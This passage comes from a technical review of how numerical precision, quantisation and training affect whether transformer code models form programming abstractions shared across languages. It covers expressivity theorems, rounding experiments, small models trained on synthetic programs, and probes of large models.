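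These thresholds are far shorter than the texts that current models read, but the theorem assumes the model keeps every partial sum in the same small format. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that quantised models often do arithmetic at regular precision. The positive result is only an existence proof. The basic construction reserves coordinates for every possible input token, though a deeper network can be much narrower.

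Adding a non-zero position number to a token's coordinate can destroy information, because some different values then round to the same result. Park and colleagues point out that storing the position in a separate coordinate avoids this.

### Nesting depth and the limits of storage

Suppose a model has to track how many brackets are open. One coordinate with b bits can distinguish at most 2^b depths, or 65,536 with 16 bits. A simple counter in bfloat16 would fail much earlier, because the format has eight significant bits and 256 + 1 rounds back to 256.

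A vector of d coordinates, each stored in b bits, has up to 2^(bd) states. If d is 4,096 and b is 16, the vector holds up to 65,536 bits. To close every open bracket in the right order, a model has to store the type of each one. Python has three bracket types, so a stack of depth D has 3^D possible contents and takes about 1.58D bits. The vector could hold a stack about 41,000 levels deep, far deeper than anything a programmer would write. A real model has less usable capacity, because it also needs the vector for other information and must be able to read the stack reliably, but it still has much more than it needs.

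The difficulty for a transformer is therefore updating its state repeatedly within a fixed number of layers, and rarely storing that state. Tracking brackets that nest one level deep takes only a single bit of memory, yet Li and Cotterell prove that their model cannot do it for strings of every length.

The same arithmetic weakens the compression argument for shared concepts, since 10 bits are enough to tell 1,000 combinations of function and language apart.

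Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use this spare capacity to avoid high precision. They write each position in binary across many coordinates, each of which only has to be −1, 0 or 1, instead of packing it into one precise number. The model's depth and width then grow with the logarithm of the context length, while the precision hardly grows. They calculate that bfloat16 rounding of activations and attention weights is good enough for contexts of around 10^38 tokens. The same kind of rounding, even with 32 bits, can make older constructions that rely on precise numbers fail at short context lengths.

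### What written steps and external tools add

A model can also get around its fixed depth by writing down intermediate results. For `f(g(x))`, it could write the nesting depth after each bracket as 1, 2, 1, 0. Each number depends only on the previous one and the next bracket, so the model doesn't have to process the whole sequence in one pass.

The number of steps a transformer writes affects which problems it can solve. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer that writes about log n steps stays within AC0 at constant precision and within TC0 at logarithmic precision. With polynomially many steps and logarithmic precision, transformers recognise exactly the problems in P, provided that attention averages over the highest-scoring positions. Yuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a transformer with constant depth and precision can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing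 T steps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes the same result as a way to solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

In the usual proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape by moving a head one cell at a time. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved, so the text serves as the memory. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves, finds the last step at which the head was in the same place, and reads what the machine wrote there. Brösamle and Eckstein also consider models that periodically replace their reasoning with a summary. The context then only has to be long enough to hold the machine's memory, even if the computation runs much longer.

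Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that one fixed transformer with finite precision cannot simulate every Turing machine, even with written reasoning. This is compatible with Brösamle and Eckstein's result because they first limit the length of the computation and then build a transformer large enough for it, while Qiao and colleagues fix the transformer and let the input grow. As a sum 1 + 1 + … + 1 gets longer, its correct value keeps changing, but position encodings lose precision and attention weights round to zero, so the model eventually cannot distinguish some lengths.

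They then prove that an agent with an external memory and simple tools for reading and writing to it can simulate any Turing machine. One transformer decides whether to continue, and another carries out the next step. Each needs only a fixed size and precision for a given Turing machine. This is not very surprising, since a Turing machine is a small fixed controller with unlimited memory. Still, it shows that low precision does not limit the system as a whole if the model can store its intermediate results in external memory.

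In their experiment, three models evaluated arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators, either in one response or as agents that replaced one operation at a time, using tools that did no arithmetic. At 30 operators, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate, but on short expressions they sometimes did no better or worse, because each extra step was another chance to fail. Since the theorem concerns an infinite case and the experiment stopped at 30 operators, the results are better evidence for the reliability of short steps than for a theoretical limit on single responses. A coding agent that succeeds in an unfamiliar language may likewise owe part of its success to its tools.

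### What models can represent and what they learn

An existence proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Brösamle and Eckstein compared theory with training by teaching small transformers to imitate a search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that summarised their work solved very hard puzzles reliably, while models of the same size that kept all their reasoning failed beyond a certain context length. Making the latter models larger helped, but increasing their precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This result fits the paper's low-precision theory better than the older theory, in which longer contexts require more bits. But Brösamle and Eckstein acknowledge that transformers are hard to train on automata tasks that the paper's construction can represent.

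Training examples can also leave the algorithm undetermined. Henry and colleagues prove that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on every string up to some length C, they agree on all strings. A finite set of examples can therefore determine the whole function in principle, but their upper bound on C can be enormous. If the training strings only just reach length C, the guarantee requires on the order of s^C random examples, where s is the alphabet size. Shorter strings give no guarantee, because a general algorithm and a shortcut may give the same outputs on them. The main theorem assumes random strings and an idealised learner that tries random weights until it fits the data, so its numbers do not apply to real code. The limitation of short examples is still relevant to experiments with short programs.

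These theorems don't settle whether models share concepts between programming languages. A model could use one internal state for "sum of the digits" in both Python and Haskell and still get the digit sum of a 10,000-digit number wrong. The same limits would apply to a model with a separate routine for each language. The theorems rule out certain algorithms that are exact for inputs of every length, but an abstraction can be general across languages without being exact at every length.

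## Measured effects of rounding and low-precision arithmetic

In bfloat16, 1 + 1/n rounds to 1 once n reaches 256. The format has seven fraction bits, so the next number above 1 is 1 + 1/128. The halfway point is 1 + 1/256, and ties round to the number whose last bit is 0, which here is 1.

Transformers compute sums like this whenever they average. Suppose attention spreads evenly over n tokens, one with the value 2 and the rest with the value 1. The average is 1 + 1/n. The stored result is 1 + 1/128 for 255 tokens, but for 256 it is 1, the same as if every token had the value 1. Real models attend unevenly and use thousands of numbers per token, so a detail lost to rounding in one number may survive in another. Researchers have measured how often trained models lose something important this way, because the theorems about finite precision don't establish it.

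### When two inputs end in nearly the same state

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, describe an extreme case called *representational collapse*. They compare a text with a copy that repeats the last token once more, and prove that the final activations at the last token become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer. The extra token's attention weight shrinks towards zero, and the other weights barely change. Both texts end in the same token, so the model also starts from the same vector at that position. The two states are therefore almost equal when they enter the next layer, where the argument repeats. When the difference becomes too small for the number format, the model has to give both texts the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them if the question was how often the token occurs.

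The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that rotary encodings do not always meet this condition, but in their simulations of a single untrained layer, the states also converged with rotary and other encodings.

The effect also appeared in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The model was asked how many 1s were in a string of 1s, then asked again with one more 1 added. By about 50 digits, the difference between the two final states was close to the limit of machine precision. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

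The behavioural tests used Gemini 1.5. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in 0, the model started to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better at naming the first digit when the 0 came first. The counting tasks were to add up ones, count the ones in a string, and count how often "car" appeared in a sentence. Errors grew quickly with length, and 100 was by far the most common answer. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the model was making a rough estimate instead of counting.

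Rounding alone does not explain the copying failure well. A string ending in 0 and a string ending in 1 have different last tokens, so the collapse theorem does not cover them. Accuracy also improved considerably when the prompt warned that the last digit was not necessarily a 1, and a warning does not add precision. Barbero and colleagues attribute this to attention, which the prompt can redirect. Gemini 1.5 is now an old model, and the lengths at which it failed are only of historical interest. Ordinary programs also rarely contain hundreds of identical tokens in a row.

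In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with exact arithmetic, different prompts almost surely never share a final state. The final state is a smooth function of the model's weights, so for any two different prompts, the weights that make their states coincide have zero volume, unless the states coincide for every choice of weights. The researchers rule out this exception by constructing weights for which the states differ. Random initial weights fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The researchers also searched directly for prompts that share a final state, making billions of comparisons on six models, and found none.

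Their theorem is compatible with representational collapse, because two different states can be too close for a number format to distinguish. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested this with models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families. No two sampled prompts shared a state at full precision or with 8-bit activations. With 4-bit activations, a small number of prompts shared a state, mostly in the deeper layers.

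If the final state identifies the exact prompt, then requests for a digit sum in Python and in Haskell never produce identical states. Any abstraction they share can only be part of the state, as Christensen and colleagues assume in their additive formula. Representational collapse does not produce such abstractions, because it merges long, repetitive texts whether or not they mean the same thing.

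### Rounding errors that end a training run

Low precision can also make a training run fail abruptly after many normal steps, which is also called collapse. In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) traced one such failure in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model design. They used FlashAttention, a method that computes attention block by block and keeps running totals. Their version stored these totals in bfloat16, where small additions to a large total can vanish. All six runs collapsed between steps 700 and 1,400. When the researchers kept the totals in 32 bits and changed nothing else, neither of two runs collapsed within 4,900 steps. A longer run was still training normally when they stopped it after 103,400 steps.

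Rounding also affected the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. For the weights that produce attention's query vectors, the gradient's median relative error was 0.734 with bfloat16 totals, almost three quarters of the gradient's own size. With PyTorch's standard attention routine, which adds up in 32 bits, it was 0.0164.

The collapse depended on the signs of the error as well as its size. When Xie and colleagues injected the error into an otherwise accurate calculation, all five runs collapsed. When they randomly flipped the signs of its elements without changing their magnitude, none of the four runs did. Random errors largely cancel, but these kept their sign from step to step and added up, inflating the query and key weights until the attention scores became extreme. Normalising the queries and keys prevented the collapse even with the original fault still active.

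Hardware vendors' versions of FlashAttention already keep these totals in 32 bits, so the experiment does not show that ordinary bfloat16 training is unsafe. The researchers also measured only whether training failed, which does not help determine whether a model learns general or task-bound abstractions, since both require a successful run.

### The same model with different answers

A trained model's answers can change with the hardware because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so should give the same answer every time.

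They ran each model on 12 hardware set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together). The table shows the results for the medium-difficulty problems in LiveCodeBench. The two DeepSeek models write long reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Problems with varying answers, bfloat16 | Same, 32-bit | Standard deviation of accuracy, bfloat16 | Same, 32-bit |
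| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100% | 19.9% | 2.28 points | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100% | 23.3% | 2.08 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.3% | 0% | 1.44 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.1% | 3.4% | 0.70 | 0.44 |

In bfloat16, the wording of the answers nearly always varied, but accuracy usually changed by only a point or two. The answers first diverged after about 50 tokens on average. For the first DeepSeek model, the standard deviation of answer length on the same problem averaged almost 8,900 tokens in bfloat16, compared with about 550 in 32-bit arithmetic.

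These figures compare hardware set-ups within each format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared bfloat16 with FP16 on the same hardware. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses ten of them for the fraction. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote different text in the two formats for 73.8% but got the same test result for 97.6%. Its solutions to the other four problems all passed in FP16 and failed in bfloat16, which could be chance.

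Du and colleagues report that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model's bfloat16 answer was identical to its 32-bit answer for 23% of problems, and its FP16 answer was identical for 82%. Since FP16 stays fairly close to 32-bit output, the HumanEval comparison is probably a reasonable guide to how code would change between bfloat16 and 32 bits, but it does not measure that change directly.

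Mathematics answers were more fragile. Switching between the two 16-bit formats changed whether 19 of 100 GSM8K answers were correct, though the total score only moved from 27% to 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was more accurate and used its usual chat format, only 2% of answers switched between right and wrong. Digits were over-represented by a factor of eight among the tokens that changed. One wrong digit can make a calculation wrong, whereas a program still works if the model renames a variable consistently.

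Du and colleagues also explain when a token changes. The model gives each possible next token v a score z(v) and picks the highest, v₁. If rounding changes the scores by Δz, another token v overtakes v₁ when

Δz(v) − Δz(v₁) > z(v₁) − z(v).

In TinyLlama-1.1B, the errors in the final activations were about equally large whether or not the answers diverged, but the gap between the top two token scores averaged 0.015 where the answers diverged and 3.93 in comparable cases where they agreed. Rounding mostly changes which token the model picks when the top two scores are nearly equal, such as in a choice between the variable names `total` and `result`. The model then continues from the token it picked, so later text can differ much more. When Du and colleagues recomputed the scores in 32 bits wherever the gap was below 0.001, the share of identical HumanEval answers rose from 36% to 61%.

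Experiments on abstractions need to allow for this variation. If an edit to a model's activations changes only the wording of a program, or moves the pass rate by a percentage point, rounding could produce the same effect. But if the edit reliably makes the model write programs that multiply digits instead of adding them, rounding is not a plausible explanation.

### Pass rates of quantised code models

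Quantisation rounds a model much more coarsely. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so 4-bit methods also store information such as a scale for each small group of weights. *Quantize with Confidence?* (Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo, 2026) applied six 4-bit methods to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B. All six compress the weights but not the activations. The table shows pass rates in per cent on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that often require several libraries, and on CoderEval, whose tasks come from real open-source projects.

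| Weights | Qwen, BigCodeBench | Qwen, CoderEval Python | Qwen, CoderEval Java | CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | CodeLlama, CoderEval Python | CodeLlama, CoderEval Java |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 41 | 27 | 20 | 23 | 24 | 31 |
| AWQ | 41 | 28 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 28 |
| GPTQ | 41 | 23 | 18 | 21 | 23 | 30 |
| GGUF | 40 | 26 | 24 | 21 | 23 | 28 |
| BitsAndBytes | 39 | 27 | 26 | 18 | 22 | 30 |
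| AQLM | 41 | 31 | 27 | 27 | 26 | 33 |
| QuIP# | 32 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 21 | 28 |

Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. On BigCodeBench, the largest of the benchmarks, QuIP# significantly reduced the pass rates of both models, and BitsAndBytes significantly reduced CodeLlama's. But AQLM significantly improved CodeLlama's pass rate, from 23% to 27%. Compression cannot add knowledge, so pass rates must also depend on something else, perhaps how the model lays out its answer.

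Quantisation sometimes changed the length of programs more than their pass rates. On CoderEval's Python tasks, all six quantised versions of Qwen wrote longer code than the original (1,367 to 1,618 lines in total, compared with 988), but their pass rates were within four points of the original's.

Afrin and colleagues also summarise earlier studies by others. In one, 8-bit quantisation caused only marginal losses in four older code models. In another, 4-bit compression caused no significant loss in models with up to 34 billion parameters, but performance dropped notably at 2 and 3 bits.

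### Does lower precision make abstractions narrower?

Quantisation did not consistently hurt one language more than the other on CoderEval. Averaged over the six methods, Qwen's pass rate went from 27% to 26.5% in Python and from 20% to 21.8% in Java. CodeLlama's went from 24% to 23.2% in Python and from 31% to 29.5% in Java. One might expect a difference between languages if quantisation damaged general abstractions in particular, but this is a weak test because both languages are very common in training data.

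Afrin and colleagues cite a study of five quantised 7-billion-parameter models that wrote programs in Lua, a small and less common scripting language. They report that the study found quantisation does more damage in languages with little training data. Results from Lua alone may not apply to other rare languages.

Even if rounding consistently did more damage in rare languages, there would be more than one possible explanation. The model might store a separate, fragile routine for each rare language, as the surface-form view suggests. Or it might have one sound abstraction of the algorithm but lose some of its weaker knowledge of Lua's syntax and libraries, which would fit the expression-gap view. The results on near-ties suggest a third possibility, that the same amount of rounding changes more tokens in a rare language even when the algorithm is unaffected, because the model is probably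 less certain of the next token in a language it has rarely seen.

To help separate these explanations, a researcher could train a probe to distinguish digit sums from digit products in the 16-bit model's activations, then apply it to the quantised model as it writes Lua. If the probe still worked while the programs failed, quantisation would probably have preserved the algorithm. None of the measurements described here includes such a test. They show that rounding often changes the wording of programs but much less often their correctness, so any link between precision and the breadth of a model's abstractions is still an inference.

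## Small models trained from scratch on artificial programs

If Gemma 4 writes a correct digit-sum program in Haskell, outsiders cannot tell how many such programs it saw in training. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) points out that many models with public weights have the same problem. Testing on new contest problems helps only partly, because outsiders cannot measure how far a new problem is from training data they cannot see.

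Some researchers train small models from scratch on artificial programs. Because they generate all the training data, they can leave out certain cases and test the model on exactly those. The approach is also cheap. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (Webb and Ramapuram, 2026) describes a 280-million-parameter model trained for under $200 of computing. Its programs are strings of one-character commands, such as `34+7=`, which states that 3 + 4 = 7. On simple arithmetic programs, the small model was 100% accurate, while OpenAI's GPT-5, working from written instructions, was 95% accurate. When Webb and Ramapuram reassigned the symbols, so that `9` stood for six, GPT-5 stopped giving useful answers, even though the instructions explained every symbol. Training a model from scratch avoids the old associations, such as `9` meaning nine,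 that a large model brings to any experiment.

### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their grids were eight by eight squares and contained obstacles and markers. Their version of Karel had five commands: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. It had no loops or conditionals, so each command produced exactly one new state.

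The training set contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands, each run on five random grids. Each training text gave the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program. A 350-million-parameter transformer learned to predict the next token of these texts. The texts never showed a grid from the middle of a run, so if a program began with `turnRight` and `move`, they showed where the robot ended up but not where it was after those two commands.

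Jin and Rinard then gave the model 10,000 new sets of grids and had it write the programs. They allowed only valid program tokens, so the score measures only what the programs did. For the first half of training, the output was repetitive and about 10% of the programs were correct. In the next quarter, the programs became much more varied, but only 25% were correct by its end. In the last quarter, the variety hardly changed and the share of correct programs rose to 92.4%. The model's programs were also shorter on average than the ones that generated the examples, so it was not simply imitating typical training programs.

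### Reading the robot's state from the activations

To find out whether the model tracked the robot, Jin and Rinard averaged its activations across layers, which gave 1,024 numbers at each step. They trained probes to predict three facts from these numbers: which way the robot would face after the next command, where it would be relative to its starting point, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a small network with one hidden layer 79.1%, and one with two hidden layers 82.3%. Each score is the geometric mean of the accuracies for the three facts.

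The scores were lowest in the third quarter of training, when the programs became varied, and then rose together with the share of correct programs. Over the second half of training, a straight-line fit between the two had an R² of 0.90 for the linear probe and 0.82 for the largest probe, where 1 is a perfect fit. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the fit uses only about ten snapshots, and any two quantities that both improve during training will correlate.

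The design gives better evidence against memorisation because every training program had at least six commands, so the texts never showed the result of running only one to five. The largest probe gave the robot's position correctly 93% of the time after one command, 75% after five and 63% after eight. Errors accumulating as a program runs would produce this steady decline. If the model had only memorised results, accuracy should jump at six commands. The linear probe's accuracy for direction did jump there, from 51.5% to 59.9%, so the model probably memorised some results as well.

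Jin and Rinard also report signs that the model represented states it had not reached yet, but the evidence is thin. Two commands ahead, the largest probe scored 77.3%, while assuming that nothing would change scored 75.6%. One command ahead, the probe did worse than that assumption, although the assumption had the advantage of starting from the true current state.

### Whether the model or the probe does the interpreting

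These scores could still fit the syntactic-record explanation, in which the activations hold only the starting grids and a list of commands, and the probe runs the commands itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, reran the model's programs, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. If the activations held only that record, the new probes would perform as well as the original ones.

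They tried two sets of new meanings. "Flip" swaps left and right turns. "Adversarial" changes all five commands. For example, `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left. The table shows the scores for the current state, in per cent.

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
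| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, so Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations hold more than a list of commands. They are probably right, but each version of the test has a weakness.

The adversarial meanings are harder to track even from a plain list. Under the original meanings, only two commands turn the robot, and the two marker commands affect none of the three facts. Under the adversarial meanings, four commands turn the robot and the fifth moves it. This added difficulty could explain part of the drop. But a constant difference in difficulty would not by itself explain why the gaps were close to zero in the middle of training and grew as the model improved.

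The flip meanings are a fairer comparison, because a mirror image is about as hard to compute as the original. But a probe can get the mirrored state by reflecting the original, so the gap should be small even if the model represents the original state. The gap was 1.7 points for the largest probe. In a further experiment, Jin and Rinard hid the five final grids and made the model process a program they supplied. The flip gap then shrank to less than one point for every probe, while the adversarial gap still reached 15 points in some cases.

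The largest probe also scored 76.1% on the adversarial meanings, which the model had never been exposed to, so the probe itself must have computed much of the interpretation. Its 82.3% on the original meanings is therefore a poor measure of how much the model had computed. The linear probe, which found less, is a more trustworthy measure.

### Changing the activations as well as reading them

Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of commands, not the model's activations, so none of these probes shows that the model uses the robot's state to choose its next command. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière did change activations, in a 37.8-million-parameter model with a simpler task. Each program is a list of assignments, such as `b=8`, `q=b` and `z=q`, mixed with irrelevant ones. The model has to find the value of a variable by following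 up to four assignments. In this example, the value of `z` is 8. The model was more than 99.9% accurate on new programs.

Wu and colleagues ran the model on a second program with a different starting number and copied parts of the resulting activations into its run on the first program. The intervention succeeded 92% of the time when they copied only the few dimensions that encoded numbers, and 87% of the time for the dimensions that encoded variable names. One attention head handled both the second and third steps of a chain, so the model reused some of its components instead of learning each step separately.

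The model also kept a shortcut. Early in training, it learned to answer with the number on the program's first line, which raised its accuracy to 56%. It later learned the general method on top of this shortcut, but even the finished model still used the shortcut when the answer was on the first line. A model can therefore have both a general abstraction and a task-bound one, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

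### The factored world hypothesis

The Karel and assignment-program experiments each use a single language, so neither can show sharing across languages. Another experiment does test this, based on a theory from *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026). The paper's *factored world hypothesis* is that transformers tend to represent the independent parts of the process that generates their data in separate sets of dimensions, at right angles to each other, even when a representation that mixes them would predict better.

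One experiment used five random processes running in parallel. At each step, their five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens, and nothing about the tokens revealed that there were five processes. Predicting one process takes two numbers. If a process has three hidden states, for instance, the model needs the probability of each, and the third follows from the other two. Five separate representations therefore need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint representation has to cover 3⁵ = 243 combinations and needs 242. In the trained model, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Larger models gave similar results, even though their 480-dimensional vectors had ample room for a joint representation.

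Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which links the parts in a way that separate representations cannot fully capture. With 20% random tokens, the activations still settled near the separate arrangement, and the model lost some accuracy as a result. With more noise, the activations reached the 10-dimensional arrangement within a few hundred training steps and expanded to more dimensions only later.

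This partly fills the gap in the compression argument for shared concepts, because training produced an economical arrangement even though the training penalty is no lower for one. Shai and colleagues think it plausible that the same happens in much larger models, but they did not test any.

### Counting dimensions when sources share a part

Separating the parts of one process differs from sharing a part among many processes. Real training text comes from many sources, and each document comes from only one of them. Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, compare this to someone who secretly picks one of two biased coins and keeps flipping it. To predict well, an observer has to infer from the flips so far which coin it is. With code, the sources can be the languages, and many of them have the digit sum in common.

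Christensen and colleagues give an example with 20 sources, each needing 10 dimensions for a part they all share and 5 for a part of its own.

Separate storage: 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions

Shared storage: 10 + 20 × 5 = 110 dimensions

Sharing saves the 19 extra copies of the common part, or 190 dimensions. The private parts take 100 dimensions either way, so the benefit depends on how much the sources have in common. With 1 shared dimension and 14 private ones per source, sharing would only reduce the total from 300 to 281.

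### Three functions in eight languages

To see whether training produces such sharing, Christensen and colleagues built an artificial process with three "functions" and eight "languages". Each function is a statistical rule for producing the symbols 0, 1 and 2. One emits groups of three in which the last symbol is usually the sum of the first two, modulo 3. Another rarely repeats a symbol. The third drifts between three states that each favour a different symbol. The language determines which tokens stand for the symbols, using a token common to all languages 80% of the time and one of its own the other 20%. Each language also inserts runs of blank tokens, which carry no information about the function or the language.

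The researchers trained two kinds of transformer on the tokens alone. Each layer could attend only to the current token and the seven before it in the first kind, and to the whole text in the second. Both predicted almost perfectly, with average penalties 0.00076 and 0.00084 above the lowest possible value.

The hardest test combines two edits:

1. The researchers give the model 36 tokens that reveal neither the function nor the language, followed by four blanks.
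2. They block attention to the 36 tokens, so that the model has to rely on the keys and values stored at the blanks.
3. They add an edit for the target function, computed only from the other seven languages, and an edit for the target language, computed only from the other two functions.
4. They check whether the model's next-token probabilities fit the target language and, on three short test sequences, the target function.

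The model with the eight-token window passed in 99% of the trials, and the model with full attention passed in 9%. The test sequences contain clues about the function, so the researchers also estimated how much probability each model gave to the target function before any clues appeared. The average was 0.95 for the model with the eight-token window and 0.33 for the model with full attention, which is the same as guessing among three functions.

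The first model's success is strong evidence that next-token prediction can produce a state that combines function and language in this modular way. The result does not depend on the blocked attention either. The edits had much the same effect with 16 blanks instead of four, which leaves the window too short for the model to look back at the description directly.

The second model's result of 0.09 shows only that it holds no reusable state at the blanks. It may still hold a shared representation at the description's own tokens, or build one when it predicts the next symbol. Because it has full attention, it can look back at the description whenever it needs to and does not need to copy the information to the blanks. Christensen and colleagues confirmed this by giving it a normal prompt that specified the right function and language, then blocking attention to the description. Without any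 edit, it passed only 0.08 of the trials. The blanks held almost nothing to edit, and differences between nearly empty states cannot carry a function from one language to another.

The window may not fully explain the contrast, because the windowed model also had eight layers and the other only four. Limited space may have mattered too. The researchers estimate that shared storage takes about 20 dimensions in this process and separate storage about 200, but both models' vectors had only 64. The experiment therefore does not show that a model with enough dimensions for separate copies would still share. The larger models of Shai and colleagues did have enough dimensions, but their task had no set of languages to share anything between.

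### What small models cannot show about large ones

Real programming languages have much less in common than these eight artificial ones, which differ only in their tokens, use the same tokens most of the time, and have no grammar of their own. The sequences that tested for the function also used only common tokens. Python and Haskell differ in how a program is put together, as the loop and the recursion for digit sums show. A model might share a concept between languages as similar as the artificial ones but not between Python and Haskell.

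Small models also generalise very differently depending on what they learned from. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a 59.5-million-parameter model to execute random programs in a simple language. The model then executed programs written by people, including binary multiplication, without any wrong tokens. Some of these runs were about 60 times as long as any in training. But unlike Jin and Rinard's model, it was trained on the individual steps of execution, and extra software kept its context short by deleting finished steps.

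Models did much worse when they had to go beyond their training data without such help. Voigt and colleagues trained models to find a formula from 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs. Performance fell by more than 30% when the right formula had a structure unlike those in training. More varied training data raised success on unfamiliar distributions, but only from about 10% to 19%. Webb and Ramapuram's model was perfect on numbers in its training range, but averaged 46% at recognising that two results were equal when their value had never appeared in training.

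A large model's training data contain some execution traces, many finished programs and much else, in proportions that outsiders rarely know, so it is unclear which of these small models a large model should resemble. None of the small models has to follow new rules stated in a prompt, and Thimmaiah and colleagues note that Jin and Rinard's evidence does not cover this ability. Christensen and colleagues' evidence that large models have reusable states comes from editing those models directly.

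## Reading programming concepts from large models

Researchers can also record a large model's activations while it processes code. Most of this work uses open models with 1 to 35 billion parameters.

### From Java types to Python types

In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) tested whether two older code models, SantaCoder-1.1B and CodeLlama-7B, represent types such as integer, string and list in the same way in Java and Python. They generated 90,000 programs in three versions: Java, Python with type annotations such as `n: int`, and Python without them. Each program defines two functions that accept different types, then calls one of them with part of its name missing, as in `y = f_?(n)`. If `n` is 666, the right function is the one that takes an integer. Names and values are random and differ between versions, so a probe cannot match programs by their wording.

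A test from Java to Python works like this:

1. The researchers run the model on the Java programs and record one layer's activation vector h at the gap in the function's name.
2. They fit a linear probe, which computes a score w·h + b for each of eight types and picks the highest. The types are strings, Booleans, integers, floating-point numbers and lists of each.
3. They freeze the probe and apply it to the model's activations on the Python programs.

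The table gives results for Python without annotations, in percentage points above a control probe trained on random labels. The control scored about 12.5%, about what guessing would score, so a result of 73 points means an accuracy of about 86%.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Argument's type | Same, misleading names | Result's type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama | Java | Java | 87 | 74 | 91 |
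| CodeLlama | Java | Python | 73 | 39 | 4 |
| CodeLlama | Python | Python | 84 | 61 | 44 |
| CodeLlama | Python | Java | 47 | 28 | 45 |
| SantaCoder | Java | Java | 87 | 71 | 83 |
| SantaCoder | Java | Python | 64 | 53 | 15 |
| SantaCoder | Python | Python | 85 | 76 | 40 |
| SantaCoder | Python | Java | 73 | 53 | 53 |

The argument's type transfers well between Python and Java, but it is also easier to infer. Quotation marks indicate a string in both languages, so the shared information may be little more than how the value is written. To infer the result's type in unannotated Python, a model has to work out which function fits and what that function returns. Probes trained on Java almost completely failed to predict this type, perhaps because Java programs state the return type and the probes relied on it. Probes trained on unannotated Python did transfer to Java, which is better evidence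 of a shared representation.

Gorgone and Carcassi also tested misleading names, such as `var_float` for an integer variable. Accuracy fell by 9 to 34 points in every case in the table but stayed well above chance. The activations therefore seem to combine a variable's actual type with the type its name suggests.

In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo found attention heads (units that each carry out one attention step) in Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B that link a variable's name to its declared type in Python, Java and Go alike. Probes trained on one language were 72% to 100% accurate on the other two. Switching these heads off lowered that accuracy to between 20% and 75%. But probes trained and tested on Java stayed at 85% or higher, so the models also carry type information specific to Java.

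### Decoding the middle layers into words

The *logit lens* is more open-ended than a probe, which can find only the property its designer chose. A model normally scores every token by normalising its last layer's vector and multiplying it by a fixed matrix. The logit lens applies the same operations to an earlier layer's vector, which shows the tokens the model would score highest if it stopped at that layer.

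In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues applied the logit lens to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B while the models translated code between seven languages. They tested all 21 language pairs in both directions, using 581 code snippets available in all seven languages. Each prompt contained four translated examples and a fifth snippet to translate. After each prediction, the researchers supplied the correct token so that an error would not affect later predictions. They compared the ten most probable tokens at every layer with an English dictionary and the keywords of 22 programming languages.

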